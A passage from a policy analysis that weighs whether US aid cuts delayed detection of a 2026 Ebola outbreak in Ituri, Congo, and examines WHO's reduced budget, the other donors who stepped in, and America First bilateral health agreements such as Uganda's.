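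If the response is equally good, an outbreak that is eight times larger when the response begins ends up about eight times larger. Suppose health workers isolate 70% of patients before they infect anyone. Each patient then infects 0.75 others on average instead of 2.5, and every current case leads to about three more before the outbreak dies out. Thirty cases lead to 90 more, and 240 lead to 720 more. If health workers isolate only half the patients, each patient still infects 1.25 others on average, and the outbreak keeps growing whether it started with 30 cases or 240. Starting small then helps mainly because it is much easier to reach 70% by isolating 21 of 30 patients than 168 of 240.

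In the CDC simulations, the chance of a very large outbreak depended mainly on how large the outbreak already was when it was confirmed. Mooring and colleagues found no evidence that this virus spread unusually fast. They also cite research showing that Ebola outbreaks detected late tend to last longer and infect more people. That correlation probably overstates the effect of delay, because in places where patients are hard to find, they are often hard to isolate too.

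The cuts could have done serious harm even if they caused only part of the delay. If cases double every two weeks, one extra week of delay means about 1.4 times as many cases, and two extra weeks mean twice as many.

### The evidence that the cuts mattered

The most direct evidence is the withdrawal of aid workers who might have noticed the deaths. In a conflict area, foreign-funded charities often hear about unusual illness before the government does. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, had worked in five of Ituri's health zones, the districts of Congo's health system. After the cuts it could afford to stay in two, according to its country director in Michigan Public's *U.S. aid cuts may have delayed detecting this Ebola outbreak*. Humanitarian funding in Congo fell from more than $900 million in 2024 to $179 million in the first year of the Trump administration.

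USAID had also trained health workers and residents to recognise possible outbreaks. Ana Bodipo-Mbuyamba, who ran its health office in Congo from 2018 to 2023, said many of those programmes ended or lost much of their funding. Daniel Bausch, a former CDC medical officer, said people with experience of past outbreaks had taken other work: "Now they're driving a taxi in Kinshasa or selling fruit somewhere." NBC News interviewed a dozen former federal employees for *Absence of USAID likely slowed Ebola detection and response, former officials say* (2026), which quotes him.

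The evidence on sample transport is more specific. Bodipo-Mbuyamba recalled that USAID had once used humanitarian money to get a plane for samples from remote parts of Ituri. American funds also paid to train health workers to store and ship samples properly. In 2026 the samples for Kinshasa, more than 600 miles away, left late and arrived in poor condition. The programmes existed to prevent such failures, but this one could account for only a few days of the delay or, at most, about two weeks.

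CDC also learned of the outbreak late, on 14 May, nine days after WHO. In Michigan Public's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026), Demetre Daskalakis, a former senior CDC official, found this odd because the agency "used to be like the first or second call". The loss of CDC's field office cannot be the reason, because the agency still had nearly 30 staff in Congo. The American withdrawal from WHO is a plausible reason. Either way, the late notice caused a delay of at most nine days.

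American support fell sharply, but the spending figures do not establish when surveillance in Ituri weakened. *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026) reports that USAID funding for Congo fell from about $1.2 billion in fiscal year 2024 to about $715 million in 2025, with only $67 million in the final quarter. According to the paper, the steepest part of this withdrawal ran into the months when the virus was spreading undetected. But that fiscal year ended on 30 September 2025, more than four months before the median estimate of the first infection, so the timing matches less closely than the paper suggests. This gap does not weaken the case against the cuts, since a charity that closes an office in September has no staff there in February.

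The United States still spent $165.8 million on global health in Congo in fiscal year 2025, up from $146.4 million in 2018, according to KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026). Prices rose by a larger percentage over that period, and most of the money in both years went to malaria, HIV and other established programmes. The total therefore reveals little about whether anyone was still watching for unexplained deaths in Mongbwalu.

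The State Department called it "false to claim that the USAID reform has negatively impacted our ability to respond", which addresses the response to Ebola but not its detection. A senior official did address detection, telling NBC News that USAID had never had staff or a programme in the area that could have detected the outbreak. The department also said that IRC held no USAID awards tied to the Ebola response, and that if IRC had cut staff in Ituri, it had done so on its own.

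The two sides may be talking about different grants. IRC says American funding for its outbreak preparedness work in eastern Congo ended in March 2025, before there was any Ebola response to fund. A grant for clean water or general health care could also have kept staff in the area without having Ebola in its title. A list of IRC's awards in Ituri, with their end dates, would settle much of the dispute. The argument that the cuts delayed detection would be much stronger if Mongbwalu was in one of the three zones IRC left.

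Most of the witnesses against the cuts had worked for the agencies that lost money or staff, which is a reason for caution, though they also know how the programmes worked. A White House spokesperson dismissed the anonymous ones as former employees "with an axe to grind". Katharina Hauck, a health economist at Imperial College London, has less of a personal stake. In The Rift Valley Dispatch's *This Ebola Outbreak Is a Nightmare. Are Aid Cuts to Blame?*, she was very surprised that Congo detected the outbreak so late, and pointed out that USAID's local partners had already lost their funding. Julie Drouet, who runs the charity Action Against Hunger in Congo, said the loss of resources had harmed detection "to some extent", according to DW's *Did US aid cuts worsen Ebola outbreak in Central Africa?* (2026). Even Jeremy Konyndyk, a severe critic of the cuts, said it was difficult to be certain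 that they had caused the delay.

### Causes other than the cuts

The strongest explanation other than the cuts for the final weeks of the delay is that the test cartridges at the laboratory in Bunia could not detect Bundibugyo. They were made for the Zaire virus, which had caused 15 of Congo's previous outbreaks, while Bundibugyo had not appeared in the country since 2012. A laboratory with limited money therefore had good reason to stock the Zaire test, and there is no sign that USAID would have supplied a different one.

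After the tests came back negative, staff in Bunia set the samples aside. Because patients were bleeding and health workers were dying, the samples should have gone to a laboratory that could look for other viruses. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who directs Congo's national laboratory, said the reflex should have been to contact Kinshasa. When the samples were eventually sent, they arrived at 17°C instead of the required 4°C, and there was too little material for the full range of tests. Flight cancellations between Kinshasa and Bunia also made transport harder.

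The aid cuts may have contributed to the poor handling of samples, which is often listed as an alternative explanation for the delay. American-funded trainers may have taught the Bunia staff to send on unexplained negative samples and pack them in ice. If that training stopped because of the cuts, the cuts would help explain the mishandling. If the staff never received such training, or received it and forgot it, the mishandling had another cause. Former officials say that USAID could have helped, but nobody has published the laboratory's training records.

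Other investigations in the region had also stalled after negative tests. Bhadelia and colleagues run a programme that collects outbreak reports from news media and health authorities. They found four clusters or suspected cases of severe illness, some with bleeding, in March and April 2026:

- On 9 March, the programme asked for information on a suspected Ebola case in Beni, in North Kivu, the province south of Ituri. No laboratory result became public.
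- On 10 March, it reported a death in Kasaï, far to the west, where several neighbours had similar symptoms. An Ebola test was reportedly negative.
- On 30 March, it reported a cluster in Burundi, near the Congolese border, that eventually reached 35 cases and five deaths. Tests for more than 200 pathogens were negative.
- On 22 April, WHO in South Sudan announced three suspected cases of haemorrhagic fever. Initial tests were negative.

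Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of these clusters belonged to the Ituri outbreak. In all four places, somebody noticed and reported the illness. The weakness was in finding a cause after the usual tests failed. The researchers add that the region often has clusters that nobody ever explains, which suggests the weakness may be older than the cuts. To tell whether it got worse in 2025, one would need to know what share of such clusters went unexplained in earlier years.

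Confusion with other diseases probably explains more of the delay in the first nine weeks. WHO said health workers had attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid. The pastor's two brothers and another relative died within weeks of his funeral, with recorded diagnoses of suspected appendicitis, haemorrhoids and tuberculosis. Better training might have made a nurse suspicious of several deaths in one family, but a nurse who saw only one of those patients would have had little reason to think of Ebola.

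After somebody burned the pastor's cracked coffin, a rumour spread in Mongbwalu that a curse was killing people connected with it. A local band recorded a song about a wandering coffin, and people across eastern Congo made videos for it. Families who blame a curse are less likely to take the sick to a clinic or tell an official about a death. By the time provincial investigators arrived in early May, some residents had become hostile to health workers. USAID had spent years building trust with communities like these, so its absence may also have worsened the distrust. But distrust was already a serious problem in the 2018–20 outbreak, when the United States was paying for much of the response.

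Armed conflict made travel dangerous, drove people from their homes and kept officials out of some areas. Miners and traders moved through the region constantly. CDC's incident manager said these conditions probably explained the late discovery. They can't fully explain the delay, because IRC worked in five zones of the same province until its money ran out.

Local authorities were also slow to report the deaths. A former mayor of Mongbwalu told Reuters that the town had lost an estimated 60 to 80 people, with six to eight dying on some days, before local officials alerted the health authorities. Officials can report that many deaths without a laboratory or a grant, although in practice a funded surveillance officer often does the reporting. Some critics blamed WHO for waiting for confirmation after 5 May before making a public announcement. But it had already sent a team to the area, so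 an earlier announcement would mainly have helped neighbouring countries and foreign donors.

### Comparisons with other outbreaks

In late 2025, after most of the cuts, Congo contained a Zaire-virus outbreak in Kasaï and Ethiopia contained a Marburg outbreak in its south-west. According to The Rift Valley Dispatch, both responses were extremely fast and close to the best anyone could expect, although by one estimate global funding for disease surveillance and emergency response had fallen by 22% that year.

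These outbreaks are strong evidence that the cuts had not left Africa unable to detect a haemorrhagic fever, but they do not show that the cuts were harmless in Ituri. In Kasaï, the standard test could detect the Zaire virus and responders had a vaccine. Ethiopia managed without a vaccine for Marburg, but both outbreaks struck fairly small and isolated communities, whereas Ituri had crowded towns, mines and a war. Capacity may also have fallen further between late 2025 and the spring of 2026 as trained people found other work.

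A quick response does not mean that detection was quick. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, notes that a system that scans news and social media picked up a sharp rise in reports from Congo in early September, just as WHO received the official report of the Kasaï outbreak. Official reporting was therefore about as fast as the online scanning, but a fair comparison with the 85 days in Ituri would require knowing how long the virus had been spreading by then.

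The 2012 outbreak around Isiro, also in north-eastern Congo, is the closest comparison by virus. It involved the same species of Ebola, with no vaccine, and del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues call the contrast between the two outbreaks "the closest thing to a controlled experiment" that epidemics usually allow. They report that Congo detected the 2012 outbreak in August, confirmed it within days and declared it over on 21 November, after 59 confirmed and probable cases and 34 deaths. Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Notes from the Field*, give 56 laboratory-confirmed cases and 17 deaths, so the outbreak's size is disputed.

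The comparison counts from the first alarm for 2012 but from the first infection for 2026. Counted from the alarm, detection took days in Isiro and ten days in Ituri, a real but much smaller difference. Hulseberg, Kumar and colleagues (2021) analysed virus genomes from Isiro and found that the virus had passed from animals to people several times, in some cases much earlier than anyone had known, so it had been in people for some time before August 2012 as well. Several separate infections from animals can also produce a modest number of cases even if each chain of transmission dies out by itself, in which case early detection deserves less of the credit for the low case count.

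The 2012 Isiro outbreak is also limited as evidence about the 2025 cuts because most of the surveillance support that ended in 2025 did not yet exist. The United States began its formal health security partnership with Congo only in 2015, during the West African epidemic. Isiro does show the value of specialists who can reach an outbreak with the right test, because a CDC field laboratory arrived within days of the first report.

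The West African epidemic is a reason not to blame the cuts for every late detection. The first patient there probably fell ill in December 2013, and the authorities declared the outbreak about three months later, in March 2014. The delay in Ituri was about as long. American budgets had not recently collapsed in 2013, but KFF describes the USAID and CDC presence in the three worst-affected countries at the time as "very limited". The case is therefore consistent with two conclusions, that long delays happen without any cut and that they happen where there is little foreign support to begin with.

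### The records that could measure the effect

Congo has recently had about one Ebola outbreak a year, and each differs in virus, place and luck. Outbreaks are too few and too varied for a comparison of those before and after 2025 to show the effect of the cuts for many years. Routine alerts for measles, cholera and yellow fever are a better source. The nurses who would report Ebola use the same phones and couriers to report these diseases, and they do so often enough to give researchers a usable sample.

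IRC withdrew from three zones but stayed in two others, so researchers may be able to estimate the effect of its withdrawal by comparing the two groups. They could collect the time from a patient's first symptoms to a laboratory result, for all these diseases, in each zone before and after March 2025. To use invented figures, if the average rose from 14 to 30 days in the zones IRC left and from 15 to 21 days in those where it stayed, the 6-day increase where it stayed suggests how much delays would have grown anyway, because of the war or a general shortage of money. Subtracting those 6 days from the 16-day increase in the zones IRC left gives 10 days as the estimated effect of losing IRC.

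This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. An aid organisation with less money may leave its most dangerous or remote zones first, and delays there might have grown faster even without the cuts. Five zones is also a very small sample. The comparison would be stronger with more charities and provinces, and with a check on whether delays in the two groups were already changing at different rates before 2025.

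The Bunia laboratory's records could indicate whether the cuts caused the two lost weeks. If staff sent most unexplained negative samples to Kinshasa in 2023 and 2024 but few in 2025 and 2026, and the change came when American support ended, the cuts would be the likely cause. If they rarely sent any in either period, the wrong test and poor habits would be enough to explain the delay.

Investigators need to find out where the early patients went in the nine weeks before that. Stored blood samples and clinic registers from February and March could show whether they visited clinics that had recently lost a surveillance programme or died at home without seeing a health worker. A programme that trained nurses could have helped the patients who visited clinics, but only one that worked with families could have reached those who died at home.

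### Emergency money and lost capacity

The United States funded the emergency response quickly and on a large scale. The State Department announced $23 million on 19 May, four days after the declaration, and by 19 June the government had pledged $375 million. KFF puts US funding at $98 million for roughly the first year of the 2018–20 outbreak and $21 million for the first six months of the West African outbreak. CDC opened its emergency operations centre two days after the virus was confirmed, compared with ten months in 2018–19. In June the White House asked Congress for another $1.4 billion, which Congress had not approved by late July.

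The 2026 pledge compares less favorably with spending on the 2018 outbreak after adjusting for the number of patients. The 2026 outbreak grew much faster, and by 25 July Congo had about 3,200 cases, nearly as many as the 3,470 it had over the 22 months of the earlier one. USAID spent $342 million on the earlier outbreak, or about $99,000 per case. The 2026 pledge came to about $117,000 per case, which is similar given that prices had risen and some of the pledge may not be spent.

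More money could speed up the response only so much. Hauck told The Rift Valley Dispatch that staff often account for 70 or 80% of the cost of an outbreak response, and that trained people are not available as soon as the funds are. In August some unpaid health workers in eastern Congo were on strike, and responders were short of protective equipment, which IRC said donors had previously paid for in Ituri. The State Department bureaus that took over from USAID also had fewer staff and little experience of running this kind of operation, as KFF explains in *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* (2026).

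American staff had not been on the front line in 2018–20 either, because officials kept them away for security reasons. By 2026, however, the network of local partners they could work through had changed, as had their connection with WHO. For the first time in a major Ebola outbreak, the United States did not formally coordinate with WHO, though CDC still helped lead surveillance and laboratory work under the joint response plan. David Heymann, an infectious disease epidemiologist and former CDC official, thought this isolation mattered more than the loss of funding, but said nobody could tell whether it would damage the response.

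HHS spent about $33 million in Congo in fiscal year 2024, before the cuts. Suppose a surveillance programme cost that much every year and the emergency it might prevent would cost the United States $1.4 billion. The programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an emergency by about 2.4 percentage points a year, even without counting lives saved. Nobody knows whether the cancelled work in Congo did that, but an effect on detection too small to show up in a comparison of a few outbreaks could have justified the spending.

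Emergency funding can build some of the missing capacity, but only after an outbreak has begun. According to a joint statement by UN agencies and their partners in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the number of laboratories able to diagnose the virus had risen from two to more than two dozen by mid-November, and responders had trained more than 17,000 community health workers. If the laboratory in Bunia had been able to run the right test on 30 April, Congo could have confirmed the outbreak two weeks earlier, when it was perhaps half the size.

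## Who stepped in, and how much they replaced

The United States found emergency money for Ituri quickly, but the couriers and surveillance officers who might have caught the outbreak earlier also need wages between outbreaks. There is some theoretical reason to expect other donors to pay them. In Hamada's model, when one contributor gives less, another that is already paying makes up two thirds of the shortfall. Snidal thought a group of middle-sized countries might even end up with a better arrangement than a dominant state had run. By the end of 2026 there were nearly two years of evidence on whether donors had done this, and the best records concern WHO.

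### WHO on a smaller budget

In May 2025 WHO's members approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27. That is about 15% less, without allowing for inflation, than the previous two-year budget, which was $4.97 billion according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO’s 2026-2027 budget proposal*. Press reports usually call it a cut of more than a fifth because they compare it with the $5.3 billion WHO first proposed, as WHO's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025) explains. WHO had never been funded at that level. Emergency appeals and polio have a separate budget of about $2 billion.

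At the same meeting, members raised their dues by 20%. eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal* puts the extra revenue at $90 million a year. That is about 70% of the dues the United States had stopped paying, and 14% of its combined dues and gifts, which averaged about $640 million a year in 2022–23. The $90 million probably excludes the American share, since a 20% rise for every member would raise nearly $120 million.

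WHO also has to collect the dues. Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap* reports that unpaid dues reached $184 million. The United States accounted for three quarters of the unpaid 2025 amount, but another 46 members had not paid within the year. WHO can suspend the vote of a government that falls too far behind, and nine governments were under suspension in May 2026.

By then WHO expected to raise 90% of its base budget, which would leave it $420 million short, according to *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026). Much of the improvement came from spending less. WHO still spent $3.4 billion in 2025 against revenue of $3.1 billion and drew on its reserves, so the Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* forecast further cuts. In September 2026 Tedros told reporters that the budget was balanced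 and that there would be no second round of cuts, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

WHO had 9,401 staff in January 2025 and expected to have 7,360 by June 2026, a fall of 22%, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization*. It dismissed 1,241 people instead of about 3,000. In a January speech to member states, published by WHO (2026), Tedros said that the higher dues had saved about 600 positions and that retirements and voluntary departures accounted for most of the other dismissals avoided. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Cutting Up to 28% of Staff by June 2026* points out that these counts leave out consultants, many of whom do the same work as staff.

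WHO's emergencies programme lost 23% of its workforce, about the same share as WHO as a whole, according to an independent oversight committee cited in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The emergency director for the Eastern Mediterranean region, which includes Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan, said that her team had shrunk by half.

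Within that smaller programme, WHO kept up the detection work that runs through Geneva. In 2025 it assessed 472 events that might have mattered internationally and confirmed 396 of them. It also sent governments 255 requests to verify reports, and 61% of them answered within 24 hours. This work rests on WHO's authority under the International Health Regulations and needs relatively few people. Field work suffered more. WHO's *Executive Overview*, its results report for 2024–25, describes cuts to surveillance, laboratory support, training and field deployments in countries, so that remaining staff could focus on the worst emergencies. WHO met six of its seven targets for helping countries prepare, but only three of eight for detecting and responding to emergencies. It also reports surveillance disruptions in 66% of countries, although that figure does not distinguish a late monthly report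 from a closed laboratory.

A reserve is one of the cheaper protections against the loss of a funder, but WHO's members had left its contingency fund mostly empty. The fund is meant to hold $100 million, and it held $17.6 million on 7 April 2026, about five weeks before Congo declared the Ebola outbreak. Twelve governments and the UN Foundation, an American charity, gave or pledged more than $17 million to the fund in the first half of the year, while WHO released more than $10 million from it, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026).

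### Governments that were cutting their own aid

Germany became WHO's largest government contributor when the United States left. In August 2026 its government proposed cutting the health ministry's international budget for 2027 by about €8.5 million, to €106.4 million. Nearly all of the cut would fall on a flexible fund for global health, which would lose 15.3% (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*). German dues to WHO would stay almost the same. Germany's overall budget was due to grow by 5.9%, to €555 billion, mainly for defence, so the cut reflected priorities more than a lack of money.

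The cut also matters because most German support for WHO carries no conditions, so it is more useful than most other contributions of the same size. WHO had moved some of its surveillance operations to Germany, where its Berlin centre analyses outbreak data. The German government had halved its funding for that centre the year before, and the 2027 draft kept the funding at €15 million.

Other European governments cut related aid. Germany reduced its humanitarian spending by 47% in 2025 and its polio contributions by 19%. Britain lowered its pledge to the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, by 15%. It also stopped funding the global polio programme directly and chose to support the work through WHO and Gavi instead, so some of that money may still reach the same laboratories. Switzerland committed an extra $80 million to WHO over 2025–28, although as WHO's host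 it has more reason than most to keep the organisation going.

Finance officials expected revenue across the whole United Nations to fall by about 21% between 2024 and 2027, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board's *HLCM 51st Session Final Report* (2026). In November 2026 Bruce Aylward, a senior WHO official, presented an estimate that health aid could be 55% below its pandemic peak by 2030, according to UA.News' *Do 2030 roku pomoc zdrowotna może spaść o 55% względem szczytu pandemii*. Comparing with the peak exaggerates the loss to routine work, since much of the peak was emergency spending on COVID-19. The projected decline still contradicts Hamada's model, in which the remaining donors give more.

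Governments gave WHO a little more money but very few staff or laboratories. To some extent, they also followed one another in cutting aid, though European governments were under pressure to spend more on defence and might have made cuts anyway.

### China

China pledged an extra $500 million to WHO for 2025 to 2030, the largest pledge any government made in response to the American exit. Spread evenly, that is $83 million to $100 million a year, or about 15% of what the United States had been giving.

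It is unclear how much of China's pledge WHO has received. In November 2026, *Les Etats membres doivent contribuer davantage, estime le candidat indonésien* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP on Boursorama, still described China as far from the top voluntary donors. Either most of the money had not yet arrived or the pledge included some of China's compulsory dues, which were rising anyway.

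China gained influence faster than it provided money. It joined WHO's Executive Board in May 2026, it and Germany jointly lead an international group on reforming global health, and a Chinese candidate is among the seven running to succeed Tedros. None of this gives China WHO's authority over reporting, and a country that delayed information about its own outbreak in 2020 may struggle to persuade others to report promptly. China's pledge to WHO also does not directly support the laboratories and field training that USAID and CDC ran in individual countries.

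### The Gates Foundation and the Pandemic Fund

The American exit made the Gates Foundation WHO's largest single funder. The foundation had already ranked second, having given about $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, nearly 10% of WHO's income. It could have moved into first place without giving more, so its new rank is not evidence that it replaced American funding. Its clearest new contribution was rescuing the household surveys that USAID had funded.

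A foundation can pay for staff, couriers and laboratory supplies quickly because it doesn't need a parliament's approval. But it cannot vote in WHO, receive an outbreak notification or compel a government to act. Its board can also change its priorities as abruptly as a new American president can.

The Pandemic Fund supports the right things, with grants to governments for surveillance, laboratories and the health workforce. But it has no independent source of money, so it can direct funds to a district that lost its couriers only if donor governments contribute. The United States had been a large donor, and many of the others were reducing their aid.

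### Africa CDC and national budgets

Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, took on part of WHO's public role in the Ituri outbreak by announcing the first case count before WHO did. It can bring African health ministers together and declare an emergency for the continent, as it did over mpox in 2024. But the International Health Regulations still require Congo to notify WHO, so Africa CDC supplements WHO's authority but does not replace it. It is also unlikely to provide money on the scale the United States did, because many of the governments that support it lost American aid themselves.

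National budgets matter most in the long run, since a ministry that pays its own couriers won't lose them because of an election in another country. In November 2025, WHO published guidance on running health systems with less foreign money, and a month later 15 governments presented national health compacts at a meeting in Tokyo. These compacts record what each government intends to do and involve no payment.

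The evidence on actual spending is mostly discouraging. In October 2026 Tedros said that some countries in the Eastern Mediterranean were closing facilities and scaling back programmes for lack of funds, according to Radio Generation's *Health funding cuts threaten millions across Eastern Mediterranean, WHO warns* (2026). The head of Solthis, a French health charity, warned that funding cuts threatened more than 10,000 jobs at national charities in countries including Guinea, Niger and Sierra Leone. Even before the cuts, few of the American partner countries had rated their own financing as secure, so most could not take over at short notice.

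The items most at risk are those donors paid for separately, such as fuel, test supplies and training. They cost little compared with a hospital, but a finance ministry can postpone them without anybody noticing until an outbreak occurs.

### American states in WHO's outbreak network

On 23 January 2026, the day after the United States declared that it had left WHO, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that California would join the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network. WHO set up the network more than 20 years ago to share information and send experts to outbreaks. It has over 360 member institutions, including laboratories, universities and charities. Illinois, New York City and New York State followed California within three weeks (Cullinan, 2026, *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network*). Colorado, Washington State and Hawaii also joined.

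They could join because the network accepts applications from institutions. WHO admits only countries, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. California therefore has no vote in the World Health Assembly and no part in approving WHO's budget.

The most important restriction is on who can see WHO's confidential outbreak updates, which it posts on a secure website for governments' National Focal Points. In 2025 these updates covered 88 events in 33 countries, plus a few announcements that each concerned several countries. The American focal point is a federal office, so state health departments have no right of their own to see the updates.

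Membership in WHO's outbreak network gives a state much of what it needs to protect its own residents. Once a week at 5 a.m., an official from California's health department joins a WHO call on emergencies around the world that federal officials used to attend, Michigan Public reported. In *Washington joins the World Health Organization’s Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network*, the Washington Governor's Office lists early-warning alerts, technical help and international training among the benefits it expects. Early alerts can help a Seattle hospital isolate a sick traveller days sooner, because staff know which disease to look for.

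In *What's behind US states joining WHO's outbreak response system*, experts told Devex they saw the decisions as mainly symbolic, a way for governors to reject the withdrawal. Newsom, for example, called the withdrawal "reckless" in his announcement. But a symbolic motive doesn't make the weekly call less useful.

States can also contribute people. The network made 111 deployments to 25 countries in 2024–25, and a state epidemiologist could join such a mission if asked. A few volunteers would restore some of the contact that American officials lost. A state like Illinois seems much less likely to fund a laboratory in Uganda, so the states replace some of the American access to information and a little of the expertise, but almost none of the funding.

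### Whether the shock brought useful reform

Some people think WHO needed a shock. In 2017 it identified its reliance on gifts from a few donors as a major risk, yet years later it still relied on the United States more than on any other donor. Budi Gunadi Sadikin, Indonesia's health minister and another candidate to lead WHO, called the American exit "not a total disaster" in CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO*, because it left the organisation with a budget similar to its pre-COVID-19 budget. He wants WHO to choose fewer projects and fund each one better before it looks for new money.

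The rise in dues is the best evidence for this view, since governments approved it while many were cutting other spending. If every member except the United States pays, dues should bring in about $550 million a year, enough to cover 26% of the two-year 2026–27 budget. The same dues would have covered only 21% of the $5.3 billion WHO first proposed, so part of the improvement comes from the smaller budget. The rise was the next step in a plan members had agreed in 2022, and the previous 20% increase came before Trump returned to office. The withdrawal may have won over some doubtful governments, but there is no way to tell how many. Members still have to vote on three more increases, in 2027, 2029 and 2031.

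Meanwhile the rest of WHO's income became less flexible. According to the Center for Global Development, donors tightly restricted 91% of their gifts, up from 87% in 2022–23. WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the base budget was 96% funded on paper, but WHO could not cover all its existing staff positions because it could not spend project money on salaries elsewhere.

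WHO removed some duplication in ways that look sensible. It reduced its headquarters from 67 departments to 36, stopped leading certain clinical trials, and left some work on women's health in emergencies to two other UN agencies. But the Center for Global Development, which wanted a leaner WHO, thought the deepest cuts were in the wrong place. The budget fell most at headquarters, where staff set standards and coordinate between countries, tasks that no national ministry can take over.

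Reform beyond WHO is more constrained. The World Health Assembly set up a group to redesign the way countries and agencies organise global health, but barred it from proposing mergers or changes to any organisation's mandate. Governments could still use the group to agree on common reporting, so that ministries would not have to write a separate report for every donor.

The committee that oversees WHO's emergencies programme said responsibility for emergencies had become less clear. Member states had set up the programme with a single line of command after the slow response to Ebola in West Africa, but regional directors were now making more of the decisions. The programme's head had also dropped a rank and no longer sat permanently with WHO's most senior managers, which the committee called a "substantial erosion" of the post's authority. These changes may not have resulted from the cuts,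 but they make it harder to argue that a smaller WHO is better organised. The committee also recalled that WHO had shrunk its emergency teams after the 2008 financial crisis, which weakened its response in West Africa a few years later.

The argument about national ownership depends mostly on what governments may do later. Speaking for 47 African countries in May 2026, Botswana's delegate asked WHO to preserve its technical expertise and support for country offices. Governments can want more control over foreign experts and still want just as many of them. If ownership is growing, ministries' own spending on couriers, supplies and surveillance staff should rise over the next few budgets and stay up when the next donor leaves.

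### How much of the lost surveillance money came back

Higher dues and pledges from China and Switzerland would give WHO about $200 million a year, a little under a third of what the United States had been giving. That is less than half of what Hamada's model predicts, even before subtracting other donors' cuts.

Surveillance did worse. The table compares the American funding that most clearly paid for surveillance with the replacement funding that can be counted. *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that WHO's emergencies programme receives $918.5 million of the $4.2 billion base budget, so the estimate assumes that 22% of any new money for WHO goes to that programme.

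| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| USAID awards for emerging diseases, cancelled in 2025 (without the Pandemic Fund and the vaccine coalition) | −320 |
| American gifts to WHO for outbreaks and crises, at the 2024 level | −171 |
| **Total lost** | **−491** |
| Emergencies programme's share of new dues and pledges to WHO | +44 |
| Grant that WHO raised for surveillance in 2025 | +18 |
| Germany's cut to the Berlin centre | −18 |
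| **Net replacement** | **+44** |

On these figures, other donors had replaced about 9% of the lost money by late 2026. If the Chinese pledge never arrives, the share falls to about 5%. If the American gifts to WHO came out of the same USAID awards, the table counts that loss twice, and the share is closer to 14%. The estimate leans high because it treats all of the emergencies programme's new money as surveillance money and subtracts only one of the European cuts.

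The estimate's largest omission is national budgets. Ministries often don't record surveillance spending separately, and where they do, it is hard to tell new spending from what they would have spent anyway. If governments in the affected countries had together spent a hypothetical extra $100 million a year, the share replaced would rise from 9% to 29%. The estimate also leaves out Pandemic Fund grants, the Gates Foundation's support for particular networks, and the money the State Department was offering governments that signed agreements with it.

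## The bilateral agreements offered in place of the shared system

In September 2025 Rubio introduced the United States' own replacement, the State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025). The United States would work mainly through bilateral agreements outside WHO. American funding would fall each year while partner governments spent more of their own money, which the strategy calls co-investment. Health ministries would gradually take over work that American charities and contractors had been doing.

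Under the strategy, the United States wants outbreaks with epidemic potential detected within seven days of emerging and contained at their source, with a response under way within 72 hours of detection if Americans are at risk. It planned to post someone with health duties to every country where it has a mission, and to use international bodies only for surveillance it could not get directly from a government.

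Congo signed on 26 February 2026, about a week after the estimated first infection in an Ebola outbreak that took some 85 days to detect, against a goal of seven. The delay is a poor test of the new model, which had hardly started. KFF's tracker *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), updated in November, still lists implementation as due later in the year.

### The case for dealing with governments directly

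Supporters of the bilateral agreements say the old system kept countries dependent. Each of the last three administrations planned to hand programmes over to local governments, but the State Department says little came of those plans. Across the 23 largest American-supported programmes, recipient governments paid 30–40% of the costs, a share that had barely changed in five years. In 2001 African governments promised to spend 15% of their budgets on health. They now spend about 7% on average, according to Think Global Health's *Tracking the America First Bilateral Health Agreements*. Poverty explains part of the shortfall, and free riding on donors probably explains some of the rest.

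The second argument is about accountability. Of the $4.7 billion a year that PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, spent directly in partner countries, about $1 billion bought supplies and $600 million paid frontline health workers. The other $3.1 billion went on training, supervision, management and similar costs. Uganda alone had 57 main contractors and more than 300 organisations working under them. A single agreement that lists what each government will pay each year lets legislators in either country see which government has paid less than it agreed to.

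The State Department treats most of that $3.1 billion as overhead and wants to cut it quickly. Some of it surely was waste, but the category also includes the training and quality checks that laboratories rely on. The department cites an analysis by KFF and Boston University in which such spending was associated with smaller health gains, but that could also happen if donors gave more help to the countries that were struggling most.

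Direct access to information may be the best argument for the agreements. The International Health Regulations do not penalise a government for hiding an outbreak, but if American aid depends on prompt reporting, a government that hides one could lose that aid. The agreements also spare the United States from relying on the World Health Organization, whose handling of COVID-19 the administration condemned.

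Some outsiders gave the strategy qualified support. The George W. Bush Presidential Center, named for the president who created PEPFAR, welcomed it in *The America First Global Health Strategy is a step in the right direction*, but pointed out that the government still had not paid many of the organisations doing the work.

### What Uganda agreed to

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between the governments of the United States and Uganda, signed on 10 December 2025, is one of the fullest published texts of these agreements. The United States plans to provide $1.72 billion over five years, and Uganda plans to add $577 million to what it already spends on health.

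| | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American funding | $410.7 million | $354.7 million | $255.5 million |
| Uganda's additional spending | $0 | $121.2 million | $217.0 million |
| American funding for surveillance and outbreak response | $5.1 million | $5.1 million | $5.1 million |
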